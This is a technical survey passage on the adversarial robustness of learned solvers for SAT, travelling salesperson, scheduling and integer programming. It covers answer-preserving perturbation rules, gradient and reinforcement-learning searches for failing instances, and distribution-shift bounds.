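(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃)

is unsatisfiable, and it remains so if x₂ disappears from the first clause and ¬x₃ from the last. Adding literals is not safe. If x₂ joins the last clause, setting all three variables to 1 satisfies the formula.

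Deletion must leave at least one literal in every clause because Geisler and colleagues treat an empty clause as if it were not there. Emptying the first clause in the example would therefore leave three clauses that x₁ = x₂ = 0 satisfies. Under the usual convention, an empty clause is false, so the formula would stay unsatisfiable.

The other option for an unsatisfiable formula is to add clauses. Suppose some of its clauses, called an unsatisfiable core, already contradict one another. Everything outside the core can change freely, because satisfying the whole formula would require satisfying the core. In

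(x₁) ∧ (¬x₁) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃)

the first two clauses form a core. The third can change or disappear, and new clauses such as (¬x₂ ∨ x₄) can join. In their experiments, Geisler and colleagues keep all the original clauses and only add new ones, so they never have to find a smaller core.

The rules differ in which formulas they can produce. With no limit on the number of changes, altering literals can turn a satisfiable formula into any other formula with the same number of clauses that the known assignment satisfies. Deleting literals from an unsatisfiable formula, or adding clauses to it, always preserves the original contradiction or a tighter version of it. Tests on unsatisfiable formulas therefore cover a narrower range, which fits the earlier result that no efficient method can generate every unsatisfiable formula with its label.

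### Changes that need no known answer

Some changes to a formula preserve its satisfiability, even when nobody knows whether it is satisfiable. Duan and colleagues take several of these from the preprocessing steps of classical solvers. Resolution takes two clauses, one containing a literal and the other its negation, and combines their remaining literals into a new clause. For example, (x₁ ∨ x₂) and (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) give (x₁). Any assignment that satisfies the first two clauses also satisfies the new one, so adding it leaves the solutions unchanged. Deleting a clause that contains all the literals of another, such as (x₁ ∨ x₂) when (x₁) is present, also leaves the solutions unchanged.

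Duan and colleagues trained networks to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same formula. A simple classifier then predicted satisfiability from the embeddings. On NeuroSAT-style formulas with ten variables, it reached 86.4% accuracy when the alterations added clauses by resolution, but 55.6% when they added the same number of random clauses. Preserving the answer evidently mattered much more than keeping the change small.

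Resolution can also expose a spurious feature. Fu and colleagues' NeuroSAT network came to rely on learned clauses, which follow from the original clauses by resolution.

An even simpler change is to rename the nodes or variables. *Distribution-Aware Programming* (2026) describes automatically synthesised solver programs for graph problems and tests them by shuffling the node labels, which leaves the graph unchanged. Average solution quality hardly changed for seven of the programs, but two turned out to rely on the labels or the input order. This test is uninformative for NeuroSAT, whose architecture guarantees the same output when variable names are swapped.

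### Adding a city to a solved map

Changing a travelling salesperson instance is harder, because moving or adding a city may rearrange the whole optimal tour. Geisler and colleagues found a condition under which a new city Z simply slots into the old tour. Let ω(A, B) be the distance between cities A and B. Visiting Z on the way from A to B adds a detour of

d(A, B) = ω(A, Z) + ω(Z, B) − ω(A, B).

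Suppose P and Q are neighbours on an optimal tour, and d(P, Q) is smaller than the detour for every other pair of cities, including pairs that are not neighbours. Then inserting Z between P and Q gives an optimal tour of the enlarged map. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take any tour of the enlarged map and call Z's neighbours on it R and S.
2. Remove Z and join R directly to S. This reduces the length by d(R, S) and leaves a tour of the old cities, which cannot be shorter than the old optimum c.
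3. The tour with Z is therefore at least c + d(R, S) long, which is at least c + d(P, Q).
4. Inserting Z between P and Q in the old tour gives a length of exactly c + d(P, Q), so no tour is shorter.

The distances only have to be the same in both directions, so they need not come from a real map. By the same argument, if the original tour is slightly longer than optimal, the new tour exceeds its optimum by no more than the original did. Checking the condition for 100 cities means comparing 4,950 pairs, which takes almost no time.

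For example, suppose four cities lie at the corners of a unit square: A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0), C at (1, 1) and D at (0, 1). The optimal tour follows the sides and has length 4. The perturbation adds a fifth city, Z, at (0.5, −0.1), just outside the side from A to B. Z is 0.510 from A and B, and 1.208 from C and D.

| Pair of cities | Detour through Z |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.020 |
| A and C, or B and D (diagonals) | 0.304 |
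| B and C, or A and D | 0.718 |
| C and D | 1.417 |

Placing Z between A and B gives the smallest detour, and A and B are neighbours on the tour, so the new optimal tour is A, Z, B, C, D, with length 4.020. For a decision-TSP network with a 2% margin, the target lengths become 4.100 for a "yes" and 3.939 for a "no". Adding more cities means repeating the check with Z counted among the existing cities.

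The condition fails for many cities whose best place in the tour is obvious. If Z is inside the square at (0.5, 0.4), the detour between A and B is 0.281, but the detour along a diagonal is only 0.007. The optimal tour still puts Z between A and B, because no good tour contains a diagonal. To allow such cities, Geisler and colleagues propose a shortcut for maps in the plane. It skips every pair of cities that are on the convex hull, the outline that a rubber band stretched around the cities would form, but are not next to each other on it. This works because an optimal tour in the plane never crosses itself. If Z's neighbours were A and C, the path through Z would separate B from D, and the rest of the tour would have to cross that path.

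This argument works only when the new city is inside the hull, which the published shortcut does not require. Take cities at (−10, 0), (0, −1), (10, 0) and (0, 5), and add one far below them at (1, −50). The shortcut places the new city between (0, −1) and (10, 0), which gives a tour of length 132.2. But a tour that reaches the new city from (−10, 0), continues to (10, 0) and then visits (0, 5) and (0, −1) has length 129.2. The full condition avoids this mistake because it compares all pairs and is not met here. Geisler and colleagues report checking their rules empirically, so the error may be rare in their experiments, but only the full condition gives a guarantee for cities outside the hull.

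### When the optimum can only improve

Geisler and colleagues' proposed rules for SAT and TSP all start from an instance whose answer is known. *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents ROCO, a framework for optimisation problems that does not need a known answer. ROCO allows only changes that lower the optimal cost or leave it the same. If the solver's cost rises after such a change, it must be further from the optimal cost than before.

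To see why, let c be the optimal cost before the change and s the cost of the solver's answer, and let c′ and s′ be the same costs afterwards. If c′ ≤ c and s′ > s, then

s′ − c′ > s − c.

If costs are positive, it also follows that s′/c′ > s/c, so the optimality gap has grown. We can conclude this without knowing c or c′, although the size of the gap remains unknown.

Loosening the constraints guarantees c′ ≤ c. In job scheduling, a precedence edge from one job to another means that the first must finish before the second starts. Removing such an edge keeps every valid schedule valid, so the best schedule cannot get longer. Suppose two machines have to run jobs a and b, which take two hours each, and job L, which takes four, and b has to wait for a. Under the rule "shortest job first", a and L start together, b runs after a, and all jobs finish in four hours, which is optimal. Without the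 precedence edge, a and b start together under the same rule, L starts two hours later, and the schedule takes six hours, although the optimum is still four.

Another way is to lower a cost. Lu and colleagues halve the cost of one trip in the asymmetric travelling salesperson problem, where the trip from A to B can cost more than the trip back. No tour becomes more expensive as a result. Suppose the tour A → B → C → A costs 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, and the opposite tour A → C → B → A costs 4 + 5 + 5 = 14. Starting at A, the nearest-neighbour rule goes to B first and produces the cheaper tour. If the trip from A to C drops from 4 to 2, the rule goes to C first and produces a tour costing 12, while the optimum is still 9.

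ROCO works with any solver, learned or classical, and on instances too large to solve exactly, but it misses some failures. If a change lowers the optimum from 10 to 8 and the cost of the solver's solution from 10.5 to 10, the gap rises from 5% to 25%, yet the test does not count this as a failure because the solution's cost fell. When Lu and colleagues halved random trip costs on 20-city instances, for example, the average tour from the classical solver LKH-3 became 2.7% shorter. A solver whose tours shortened by only 1% might well have moved further from the optimum and still passed the test.

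Moving cities freely gives no such guarantee. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for problems with several competing objectives and includes ROCO among its comparisons. The old optimum can't be used after such a change, so the paper compares each learned solver with a classical method run on the new instance. For routing, that method is a heuristic, so the measured gap depends partly on the quality of its solutions.

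### How much change to allow

The perturbation budget, written Δ, is the largest change a test allows. In image classification it has to be small to keep the label correct. With a sound rule the answer is correct after any number of changes, so the budget instead limits how far the test instances can move from the originals. How well it predicts performance in real use is a separate matter. Each rule counts changes in its own units:

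| Change | What must be known first | What the budget counts | Limit in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering literals | a satisfying assignment | literals added or removed, as a share of all literals | 5% |
| Deleting literals | that the formula is unsatisfiable | literals deleted, as a share of all literals | 5% |
| Adding clauses | that the formula is unsatisfiable | new clauses, as a share of the original number | 25% |
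| Inserting cities | an optimal tour | cities added | 5 |
| Removing precedence edges | nothing | edges removed | 20 |
| Halving trip costs | nothing | trips made cheaper | 20 |

The first four limits are from Geisler and colleagues and the last two from Lu and colleagues. A 40-variable formula from NeuroSAT's generator has about 200 clauses and a thousand literals, so a test may alter 50 literals or add 50 clauses. Flipping a sign counts as two changes, because it removes one literal and adds another.

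The limits are not comparable across problems. Adding five cities enlarges a 20-city map by a quarter. It also takes a 40-city map beyond the sizes the decision-TSP network was trained on, so part of any drop in accuracy on those larger maps may come from size alone.

### Why accuracy and robustness need not conflict

Training an image classifier to withstand perturbations often lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Suggala and colleagues attribute this apparent conflict to a flawed definition of robustness, which requires the same output everywhere within distance r of an image, even where the correct label changes. NeuroSAT's pairs of formulas illustrate the flaw. If robustness meant giving the same output after any one-literal flip, an exact SAT solver would fail on every pair. A solver that passed would have an accuracy of 50%, because it would be wrong about one formula in each pair.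 *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (2024) derives a general version of this conflict, which arises when no nearly optimal predictor is smooth.

Suggala and colleagues remove the conflict by counting only perturbations that leave the correct label unchanged. Geisler and colleagues apply the same reasoning to combinatorial problems, where a sound rule always supplies the correct answer. Let R(f) be the probability that solver f is wrong on an instance from the data distribution, and let R_adv(f) be the probability that it is wrong on at least one allowed version of the instance, including the unchanged one. The argument then goes as follows:

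1. An exact solver is right on every instance, so its R is 0.
2. The test compares each changed instance with its correct answer, which is also the exact solver's answer, so its R_adv is 0 as well.
3. Any other solver with an R_adv of 0 is right on the unchanged instances too, so its R is also 0.

A solver can therefore be as robust as possible without giving up accuracy. This requires deterministic labels. A formula is either satisfiable or not, whereas people can disagree about what a blurred photograph shows. If an instance has several optimal tours, the loss must also treat them as equally good, as the optimality gap does.

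A solver can be right on every instance the generator produces and still be wrong on slightly changed ones, for example because it relies on a spurious feature. Testing on perturbed instances can therefore reveal failures that testing on the generator's own instances does not.

The argument assumes unlimited model capacity, meaning that the available models include an exact solver. The corresponding theorem by Suggala and colleagues allows practically any mathematical function as a model, but real networks are far more limited. A fixed-width network whose number of message-passing rounds grows polynomially with formula size runs in polynomial time, so it cannot be exact at every size unless P equals NP. A network could in principle store the answers for all formulas up to some fixed size, but it would be impractically large.

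With a limited model, the conflict can return even when every label is correct. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs a task in which each input is a random bit string plus one small number that reveals the answer. A trivial classifier that reads only the number is always right, but a tiny perturbation can erase the number, and then no fast classifier does noticeably better than guessing. A robust classifier exists, but it has to work out the answer from the bits, which takes exponential time.

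The sign counts in planted 3-SAT formulas are a similar clue. If 4/7 of the literals agree with the planted assignment, flipping about one literal in 14 balances the signs, and the formula stays satisfiable as long as each clause keeps a true literal. A network that relied on sign counts would then need another way to find the answer.

Limited data can have the same effect as limited capacity. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a case in which the true function makes no errors on ordinary or perturbed inputs, yet training on correctly labelled perturbations raises the model's error on ordinary inputs. The extra examples lead the model to fit local detail at the expense of the overall pattern. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy shrank as the training set grew.

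When Zhou and colleagues trained the routing solver POMO on perturbed maps of 100 cities, it became more robust but worse on ordinary maps. Wrong labels cannot be the cause, because POMO learns from the lengths of its own tours, not from labels. Combining several models partly removed this trade-off, which supports their view that a single model had too little capacity.

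## Searching for the instances a solver gets wrong

A 40-variable formula from NeuroSAT's generator has about 200 clauses, and any of 80 literals could appear in each one. That gives 16,000 places to add or remove a literal, and more than 10¹⁴⁰ ways to change 50 of them. Nobody can run a network on every permitted version, so finding the ones it gets wrong requires a search.

The search looks for the permitted version of a formula that produces the highest loss, called the worst-case loss. For a satisfiable formula, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to "satisfiable", so the search looks for the version that the network is most confident is unsatisfiable. Unlike training, the search keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the formula to raise the loss.

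### Following the gradient on a formula

Geisler and colleagues used projected gradient descent, a standard way to find images that fool a classifier. The gradient estimates, for every number in the input at once, how much the loss would change if that number rose slightly. A formula has no such numbers, because a literal is either in a clause or not. The search gets around this by letting a literal be partly in a clause. Every possible edge between a literal and a clause in NeuroSAT's graph gets a weight between 0 and 1, which scales the messages along that edge. For satisfiable formulas, the procedure is as follows:

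1. Give every possible edge a change value of 0. A value of 1 would add a missing edge or remove an existing one.
2. Run the network, compute the gradient of the loss, and move the change values in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the values back onto what the test allows. This means lowering them until their total fits the budget, and resetting to 0 any change that would break the rule.
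4. Repeat the last two steps up to 500 times and keep the values that gave the highest loss.
5. Treat each value as a probability and draw 19 ordinary formulas. Make a 20th from the largest values, and keep whichever formula has the highest loss.

Suppose the formula is (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃), the known solution is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, and the budget is two changes. After a gradient step, the values for the second clause might be 0.9 for removing x₂, 0.8 for adding ¬x₁ and 0.6 for removing x₃. They add up to 2.3, which exceeds the budget, so the projection lowers each by 0.1. Removing x₃ would leave the clause without a true literal, so its value is set to 0. The other two changes have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, so a random draw includes both 56% of the time and produces (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃).

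The final draws matter because a formula with fractional edges is not a real formula, and a high loss on it does not guarantee a high loss on the formulas drawn from it.

For unsatisfiable formulas, the search either deletes literals by removing existing edges or adds new clauses and chooses their literals. Any such search can miss the worst formula, so the measured adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

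### How far NeuroSAT's accuracy fell

Geisler and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on 50,000 formulas with 10 to 40 variables. It recognised 79% of the satisfiable formulas in an ordinary test set. When the search could change 5% of the literals, a single gradient step reduced accuracy on these formulas to 26%, and the full search reduced it to below 20%. Changing 0.2% of the literals, or two in a formula with a thousand, was enough to reduce it to below 50%.

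The table shows accuracy on satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas together. The larger formulas were outside the training range.

| Test formulas | 10 to 40 variables | 50 to 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 89.1% | 81.1% |
| Changed at random | 86.4% | 78.6% |
| Changed by the search | 50.0% | 39.4% |

The search was much less successful on unsatisfiable formulas. Deleting literals caused errors in 30% of cases, and accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas barely fell below 50% even with 50 to 100 variables. This fits Selsam and colleagues' suggestion that NeuroSAT predicts "satisfiable" only once it has found a satisfying assignment. If so, the search only has to keep the network from finding an assignment to cause an error on a satisfiable formula, whereas on an unsatisfiable one it has to make the network behave as if it had found an assignment that does not exist.

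NeuroSAT typically settled on its answer after about 15 rounds of message passing on unchanged satisfiable formulas. It almost never reached the right answer on the changed ones, and took longer when it did.

### What random changes and classical solvers control for

Accuracy could drop because NeuroSAT is inaccurate on any formula that differs from its training data. Random changes test this because they follow the same budget and rule. One random change of 5% of the literals lowered accuracy on satisfiable formulas only from 79% to 74%, so the drop in accuracy depends on which literals change as well as how many. For maps, random changes also control for size, since five randomly placed cities enlarge a map as much as five carefully placed ones.

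The comparison somewhat favours the search, which keeps the worst of 20 final formulas while the random baseline draws only one. For a fairer measure, Geisler and colleagues counted how many random versions of a formula they had to draw to match the search's loss.

| Type of change | 1% of literals | 5% of literals |
|---|---|---|
| Altering literals in satisfiable formulas | 1,257 draws | 9,532 draws |
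| Deleting literals from unsatisfiable formulas | 749 draws | 4,854 draws |

Counting stopped at 20,000 draws, so the true averages may be higher. Twenty draws would not have been enough to match the search, but someone without access to the gradients could often find damaging formulas by trying a few thousand random changes.

Geisler and colleagues checked whether the search found formulas that are hard for every solver, which random changes can't show. They timed two classical solvers, Glucose and MiniSAT, on 100 formulas with 50 to 100 variables before and after each type of change. The table gives average times in milliseconds.

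| Type of change | Glucose, before | Glucose, after | MiniSAT, before | MiniSAT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting literals (unsatisfiable) | 0.190 | 0.034 | 0.135 | 0.019 |
| Adding clauses (unsatisfiable) | 0.194 | 0.082 | 0.151 | 0.059 |
| Altering literals (satisfiable) | 0.132 | 0.139 | 0.098 | 0.138 |

Glucose and MiniSAT both solved the changed unsatisfiable formulas faster than the originals. On satisfiable formulas, Glucose took about the same time as before. MiniSAT's average time rose by 41%, but its times varied so much that the increase could be due to chance. The changed formulas were still trivial for classical solvers, so NeuroSAT did not fail because they were harder in general.

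### Moving the added cities

City coordinates are already continuous, so the TSP version of the search needs no fractional edges. It places five new cities at random positions that meet the detour condition, then moves them in the direction that raises the loss. If a move makes a city break the condition, the search takes up to three extra gradient steps to try to bring it back. When the search next runs the network, it leaves out any city that still breaks the condition.

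For the decision-TSP network, the search also updates the target length so that it stays 2% above or below the new optimum. On maps of 20 to 40 cities where a short enough tour existed, adding five cities fooled the network in most cases. As with NeuroSAT, the search succeeded less often when the correct answer was "no". The convex-hull shortcut can overstate the optimum when a new city lies outside the hull, but this does not undermine the main result. The tour that the rule constructs exists and meets the target, so "yes" is still correct.

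ConvTSP was harder to attack directly because gradients do not pass easily through the step that turns its edge probabilities into a tour. Geisler and colleagues instead moved the cities to make the edge probabilities as wrong as possible, then measured the resulting tours. With five cities added to maps of 20, the optimality gap exceeded 2%. For comparison, farthest insertion, a simple rule that repeatedly adds the most distant remaining city, has a gap of 2.3% on ordinary maps. A search that targeted tour length might have found worse cases.

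ConvTSP can also answer the decision problem by checking whether the tour it finds is within the target. It did better at this than the decision-TSP network, but the added cities still lowered its performance by 10% in relative terms.

### Searching without gradients

Classical solvers such as LKH-3 provide no gradients to guide the search, so ROCO, a framework by Lu and colleagues, treats the solver as a black box. It changes an instance, runs the solver and uses only the objective value of the solution. ROCO's changes never make the optimal value worse, so a worse solution means a larger gap from the optimum.

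The main version trains a second network by reinforcement learning to choose the changes. In the asymmetric travelling salesperson problem, this network picks a starting city and then a destination, and ROCO halves the length of that trip. The reward is the increase in the length of the solver's tour. After training on 50 instances, the network makes up to 20 changes to each new instance. It follows several promising sequences of changes in parallel and keeps the worst result. Lu and colleagues also tried simpler searches, including simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts an unhelpful change to escape a dead end.

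On 20 test instances with 50 cities each, the average tour cost changed as follows.

| Solver | Random changes | Reinforcement-learning search |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | −0.1% | +10.3% |
| Furthest insertion | −0.2% | +7.0% |
| MatNet | −0.8% | +2.2% |
| LKH-3 | −0.8% | +0.35% |

MatNet is a learned solver that works from a table of trip costs. In percentage terms, its tours worsened about six times as much as those of LKH-3, but far less than those of the two simple rules. Neural networks are therefore not the only solvers sensitive to well-chosen changes. Random changes made every solver's tours slightly cheaper, as expected when some trips cost less.

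Lu and colleagues searched separately against each solver and do not report how LKH-3 did on the instances found for MatNet, so the experiment has no equivalent of the Glucose and MiniSAT test. The searches found worse instances for MatNet than for LKH-3, but some of MatNet's bad instances may also be harder for solvers in general.

Lu and colleagues also compared the usual MatNet, which is trained on new random instances throughout, with a version trained on a fixed set of 10,000. They conclude that fresh data made the network more robust, but the evidence is weak. Under the reinforcement-learning search, tour costs rose by 2.15% for the usual version and 2.22% for the fixed-data version on 50 cities, and by 1.98% and 2.19% on 100 cities. Under simulated annealing, the fixed-data version did slightly better on 50 cities, with an increase of 1.8% against 2.0%. Fresh data did give slightly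 better tours on unchanged instances of all three sizes tested.

A solver can suffer a large relative loss and still be a good choice. In job scheduling with 100 jobs, ROCO removed precedence edges and lengthened the schedules of a heuristic called Tetris by 15%, compared with 4% for random removals. Even after the search, Tetris's schedules were 9% shorter than those "shortest job first" produced on the original instances.

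### The 20% loss reported for Gurobi

An integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Lu and colleagues report that Gurobi, a leading commercial solver for these problems, can lose more than 20% of its solution quality on one task with a one-second time limit.

In that task, each set contains some black and some white elements. The solver chooses sets to cover as much black weight as possible while covering at most k white elements. ROCO adds black elements to sets, which cannot lower the best achievable weight. On the smallest instances, which have 30 sets, the weight Gurobi covered in one second fell 24%, from 18.9 to 14.3. The drop was about 12% on two larger sizes, with time limits of two and five seconds. In plain maximum coverage, which limits the number of sets instead of the number of white elements, the drop was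 only 1.1% to 1.5%.

Gurobi is an exact solver, so it would find the optimum on these instances too if it had enough time. On the two larger sizes, a greedy rule covered more weight than Gurobi even on the unchanged instances, so Gurobi was evidently far from done when it reached the time limit. Lu and colleagues also ran it without a time limit and found that the changed instances took much longer to solve. The 20% loss, measured on ten test instances per size, therefore reflects slower solving. It is not comparable to NeuroSAT's errors, which are wrong answers from a network that had finished running.

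Performance dropped more for CBC, an open-source solver. On plain maximum coverage with a half-second limit, it covered 30% less weight, and on some instances it found no valid solution in time.

### Tests of newer solvers

NeuroSAT, the decision-TSP network and ConvTSP date from 2018 and 2019, and MatNet from 2021, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often current solvers fail. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 check newer methods for similar weaknesses.

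Liu and colleagues used a gradient search to find instances that multi-objective solvers built on POMO, a transformer, handle poorly. These solvers return a set of solutions with different trade-offs, and the gap measures how far the set's quality and variety fall short of a classical method's. On vehicle-routing instances with 100 customers, the search raised the gap of the solver CNH from 0.62% to 3.99%, but that of another, EMNH, only from 4.11% to 4.32%. Liu and colleagues also drew instances from skewed distributions, such as the log-normal. The gaps on these were generally smaller than on ordinary instances, so changing the distribution without a search would have made the solvers look robust.

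Nair, Peng and Ravindran (2026), in *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates*, tested POMO and the diffusion solver DIFUSCO by changing instances in ways that have a known effect on the optimum. They drew the changes at random and used classical solvers to check that each was valid. One change rotates or reflects the map, which leaves every distance the same. Another adds a second city at the same position as an existing one. A solver fails if its tours before and after the change differ in length at all when both are measured on the original map.

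| Cities | POMO's average gap | Failures after rotation or reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.023% | 12.7% |
| 50 | 0.126% | 50.1% |
| 100 | 0.348% | 89.5% |

These failure rates are high despite the small gaps because even a tiny difference in length counts as a failure. In vehicle routing, where POMO failed this test on 95.7% of instances, the median difference was 0.35% of the reference cost. POMO can avoid nearly all failures of this type by solving all eight orientations of a map and keeping the best tour, but it still failed on 23% of the 100-city maps with a duplicated city when it did this.

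Nair and colleagues used two further controls, copies of POMO with random weights and the nearest neighbour rule. The random copies failed on every rotated or reflected map, so the dependence on orientation does not come from training. Nearest neighbour passed that test but failed on 26% to 30% of maps when a new city was added halfway along an edge of the optimal tour, so some of these inconsistencies also affect simple classical rules.

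DIFUSCO was tested on maximum independent set, the problem of finding the largest group of nodes in a graph with no edges between them. Adding a separate, unconnected graph should not affect the answer for the original graph, but it changed the size of DIFUSCO's solution for that graph in 35.6% of tests. The failures came from a step that rescales the scores of all nodes together. Rescaling within each connected part removed these failures without changing any of the original predictions.

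### Language models as search tools

Some recent searches use language models to write the instances or the programs that generate them. *ACEvo* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite programs that generate TSP maps, keeping the programs whose maps give heuristics the largest gaps. With 500 cities, one local-search heuristic's gap rose from 1.0% on standard maps to 13.3% on the generated ones, and another's rose from 2.1% to 13.6%. The generators can produce any map, so these results do not measure the effect of small changes, and the gaps depend on separately computed reference tours.

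*MOSAIC* (2026) describes a search that scores each instance by the ratio of one heuristic's cost to another's. If both do equally badly on an instance, it scores about 1. The search objective thus includes the comparison with a second solver, which Geisler and colleagues made after their search.

For integer programs, Singla, Pareek and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback*, trained a language model to write instances that take the solver SCIP a long time. The reward depends mainly on how many nodes, or subproblems, SCIP explores in its search tree. A model can inflate this number by writing large or badly formulated instances, so the reward also favours instances of the requested size and gives no credit for certain known tricks. On facility-location problems, the trained model's median instance needed 1.7 to 5 times as many nodes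 as the untrained model's. To check that the instances did not merely exploit quirks of SCIP, Singla and colleagues also ran the solvers Gurobi and HiGHS on them, and the trained models' instances were still harder.

Searches can also lead to proofs. In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) took bad instances that a language-model search had found for standard heuristics and refined them by hand into general constructions. These give the strongest known lower bounds on how badly the heuristics can do on several problems, including bin packing and the knapsack problem.

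Learned methods do better on milder tests. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) evaluates a network that decides when an integer-programming solver can stop. Randomly scaling up the parameters of the instance generator caused no systematic loss of solution quality. Mojžíšek and colleagues argue that their SAT networks generalise beyond the training distribution because the networks solve more formulas when given more computation at test time. Neither experiment searched for damaging changes, and NeuroSAT also did well until it was tested with carefully chosen literals.

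## What a perturbation budget measures about generalisation

Geisler and colleagues propose that the perturbation budget Δ models the severity of a distribution shift between training and test data, since a sound rule keeps the correct answer known after any number of changes. If they are right, adversarial accuracy at increasing budgets would predict how well a solver handles formulas or maps from another source. This works for shifts that the permitted changes can produce, but they cannot produce many of the shifts that solvers encounter in use.

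### A bound from pairing instances

Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution of instances met in use. Suppose there is a way to draw an instance x from P and change it by a permitted perturbation of size at most Δ so that the results follow Q exactly. This pairs every instance met in use with a training instance and preserves both distributions. A bound then follows in three steps:

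1. In each pair, the changed instance is one of the permitted versions of x, so the solver's loss on it is at most the worst-case loss around x.
2. The same inequality holds for the averages over all pairs.
3. The changed instances follow Q and the original ones follow P, so

average loss on Q ≤ average worst-case loss on P at budget Δ.

If the loss counts errors, accuracy in use is at least the true adversarial accuracy at Δ.

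A solver's adversarial accuracy on its training distribution can be higher than its accuracy in use, even if every instance met in use is close to some training instance. Suppose the training generator outputs formulas A and B equally often, while in use formula C comes up 75% of the time and D 25%. C is a permitted version of A only, and D of B only. A solver that is wrong only on C has an adversarial accuracy of 50%, because it fails on a permitted version of A but on none of B. Its accuracy in use is 25%. The two distributions can't be paired so that each formula in use is matched with a training formula it is a permitted version of, because C makes up three quarters of the instances in use and A only half of the training distribution.

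A looser form of the bound allows the pairing to exceed the budget for a share ε of the instances. The error rate in use is then at most the adversarial error rate plus ε. In the example, C needs another 25% that A cannot supply, so the bound is 50% + 25% = 75%, which equals the solver's error rate.

### Wasserstein distances between distributions

The ∞-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at most r exactly when some pairing moves no instance further than r. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) uses this fact to define risk under distribution shift. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that the bound cannot be improved without further information about Q, because the highest expected loss among all distributions within distance r of P equals the average worst-case loss at r. Replacing every instance with its worst permitted version gives a distribution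 that reaches this maximum.

Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the model with the lowest worst-case expected loss over a set of distributions. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) shows that adversarial robustness is the special case in which this set is an ∞-Wasserstein ball. The perturbation rules for satisfiability do not strictly define a distance, because they allow some changes, such as deleting a literal from an unsatisfiable formula, but not the reverse. The pairing argument still applies because it does not require reversing any change.

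Other Wasserstein distances limit the average move instead of the largest one. The best known is the 1-Wasserstein distance, which *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) relates to the effort of moving a pile of earth. An average shift of one literal could mean that every formula changes by one literal, or that 1% of formulas change by 100 literals. A perturbation budget of one literal covers only the first case.

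Bounds based on average distance usually assume that the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that it rises by at most some constant L per unit of distance. The loss on Q is then at most the loss on P plus L times the distance. This bound is nearly useless for a SAT classifier. If changing a few literals turns a right answer into a wrong one, one of those changes must have raised the error from 0 to 1. L is therefore at least 1 per literal, and the bound allows an error rate of 100% once the average shift reaches one literal.

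*Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (2026) states a bound of this type for learned solvers. The average excess cost in testing is at most the average excess cost in training plus the 1-Wasserstein distance multiplied by two constants. One constant limits how fast the solver's output changes with the instance, and the other limits how fast the cost changes with the solution. The theorem is false as stated. A solver that always visits the cities in their numbered order is a counterexample. Its output never changes, so the first constant is 0 and the bound implies that its excess cost cannot grow. But the numbered order could be optimal on every training map and poor on every test map. The theorem also needs a limit on how fast the cost of a fixed solution changes with the instance, and the bound needs an extra term for this change. Tour length has such a limit, since moving one city by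 a distance s changes the length of any tour by at most 2s.

Worst-case results can replace the Lipschitz assumption. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) evaluates risk under distribution shift through worst cases over balls whose radius R is free to choose. A simple version follows from the looser form of the pairing bound. If the average shift is μ, at most a share μ/R of the instances can move further than R, so

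error in use ≤ adversarial error at R + μ/R.

Suppose satisfiable formulas shift by five literals on average, and R is 50 literals. Then at most 10% of them move further than R. NeuroSAT's adversarial error at about this budget is above 80%, so the bound is valid but allows an error rate of more than 90%, which is not a useful guarantee for a solver this fragile.

### Distances between individual maps

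All these distances between distributions depend on a distance between instances, and for maps there are several reasonable choices. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Robust Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Wasserstein-Based Coresets*, match the cities of one map to those of another. For two maps with n cities each, the distance is

d(x, y) = min √( (1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − e(y_σ(i))‖² ),

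where the minimum is over all matchings σ and all rotations, reflections and translations e. A rotated copy of a map is at distance 0 from the original, which makes sense because the best order of the cities is the same. A shrunken copy is not. If a square with sides of length 1 shrinks to sides of length 0.5, each corner moves 0.354 closer to the centre, so the distance is 0.354 even though the best tour visits the corners in the same order.

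This measure can give a different result from a budget that counts added cities. Adding five cities beside existing ones uses the same budget as adding five in an empty corner, but changes the layout much less.

Wang and colleagues use the distance to choose a small training set in which every map of a much larger set has a representative within distance r. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in this distance, replacing each map with its representative changes the average loss by at most L·r. This is the pairing argument with the representatives in place of the original training maps.

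They trained the diffusion solver DIFUSCO on 4,003 maps chosen this way. On TSPLIB, its tours averaged 153.1 in length, compared with 190.8 after training on a random selection of the same size and 129.4 after training on all 128,000 maps. Adding a simple local search narrowed the gap between the two selections, with averages of 113.6 for the chosen maps and 115.9 for the random ones. Choosing maps that cover the space evenly helped, but the experiment doesn't test the Lipschitz assumption because it doesn't show how loss grows with distance from the training maps.

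The paper's tests on uniformly scattered maps are weaker evidence of robustness to shift, because the full training set already contained 3,000 such maps alongside 125,000 of another type. The selection method favours variety, so it probably selected more of the rare type than a random draw would.

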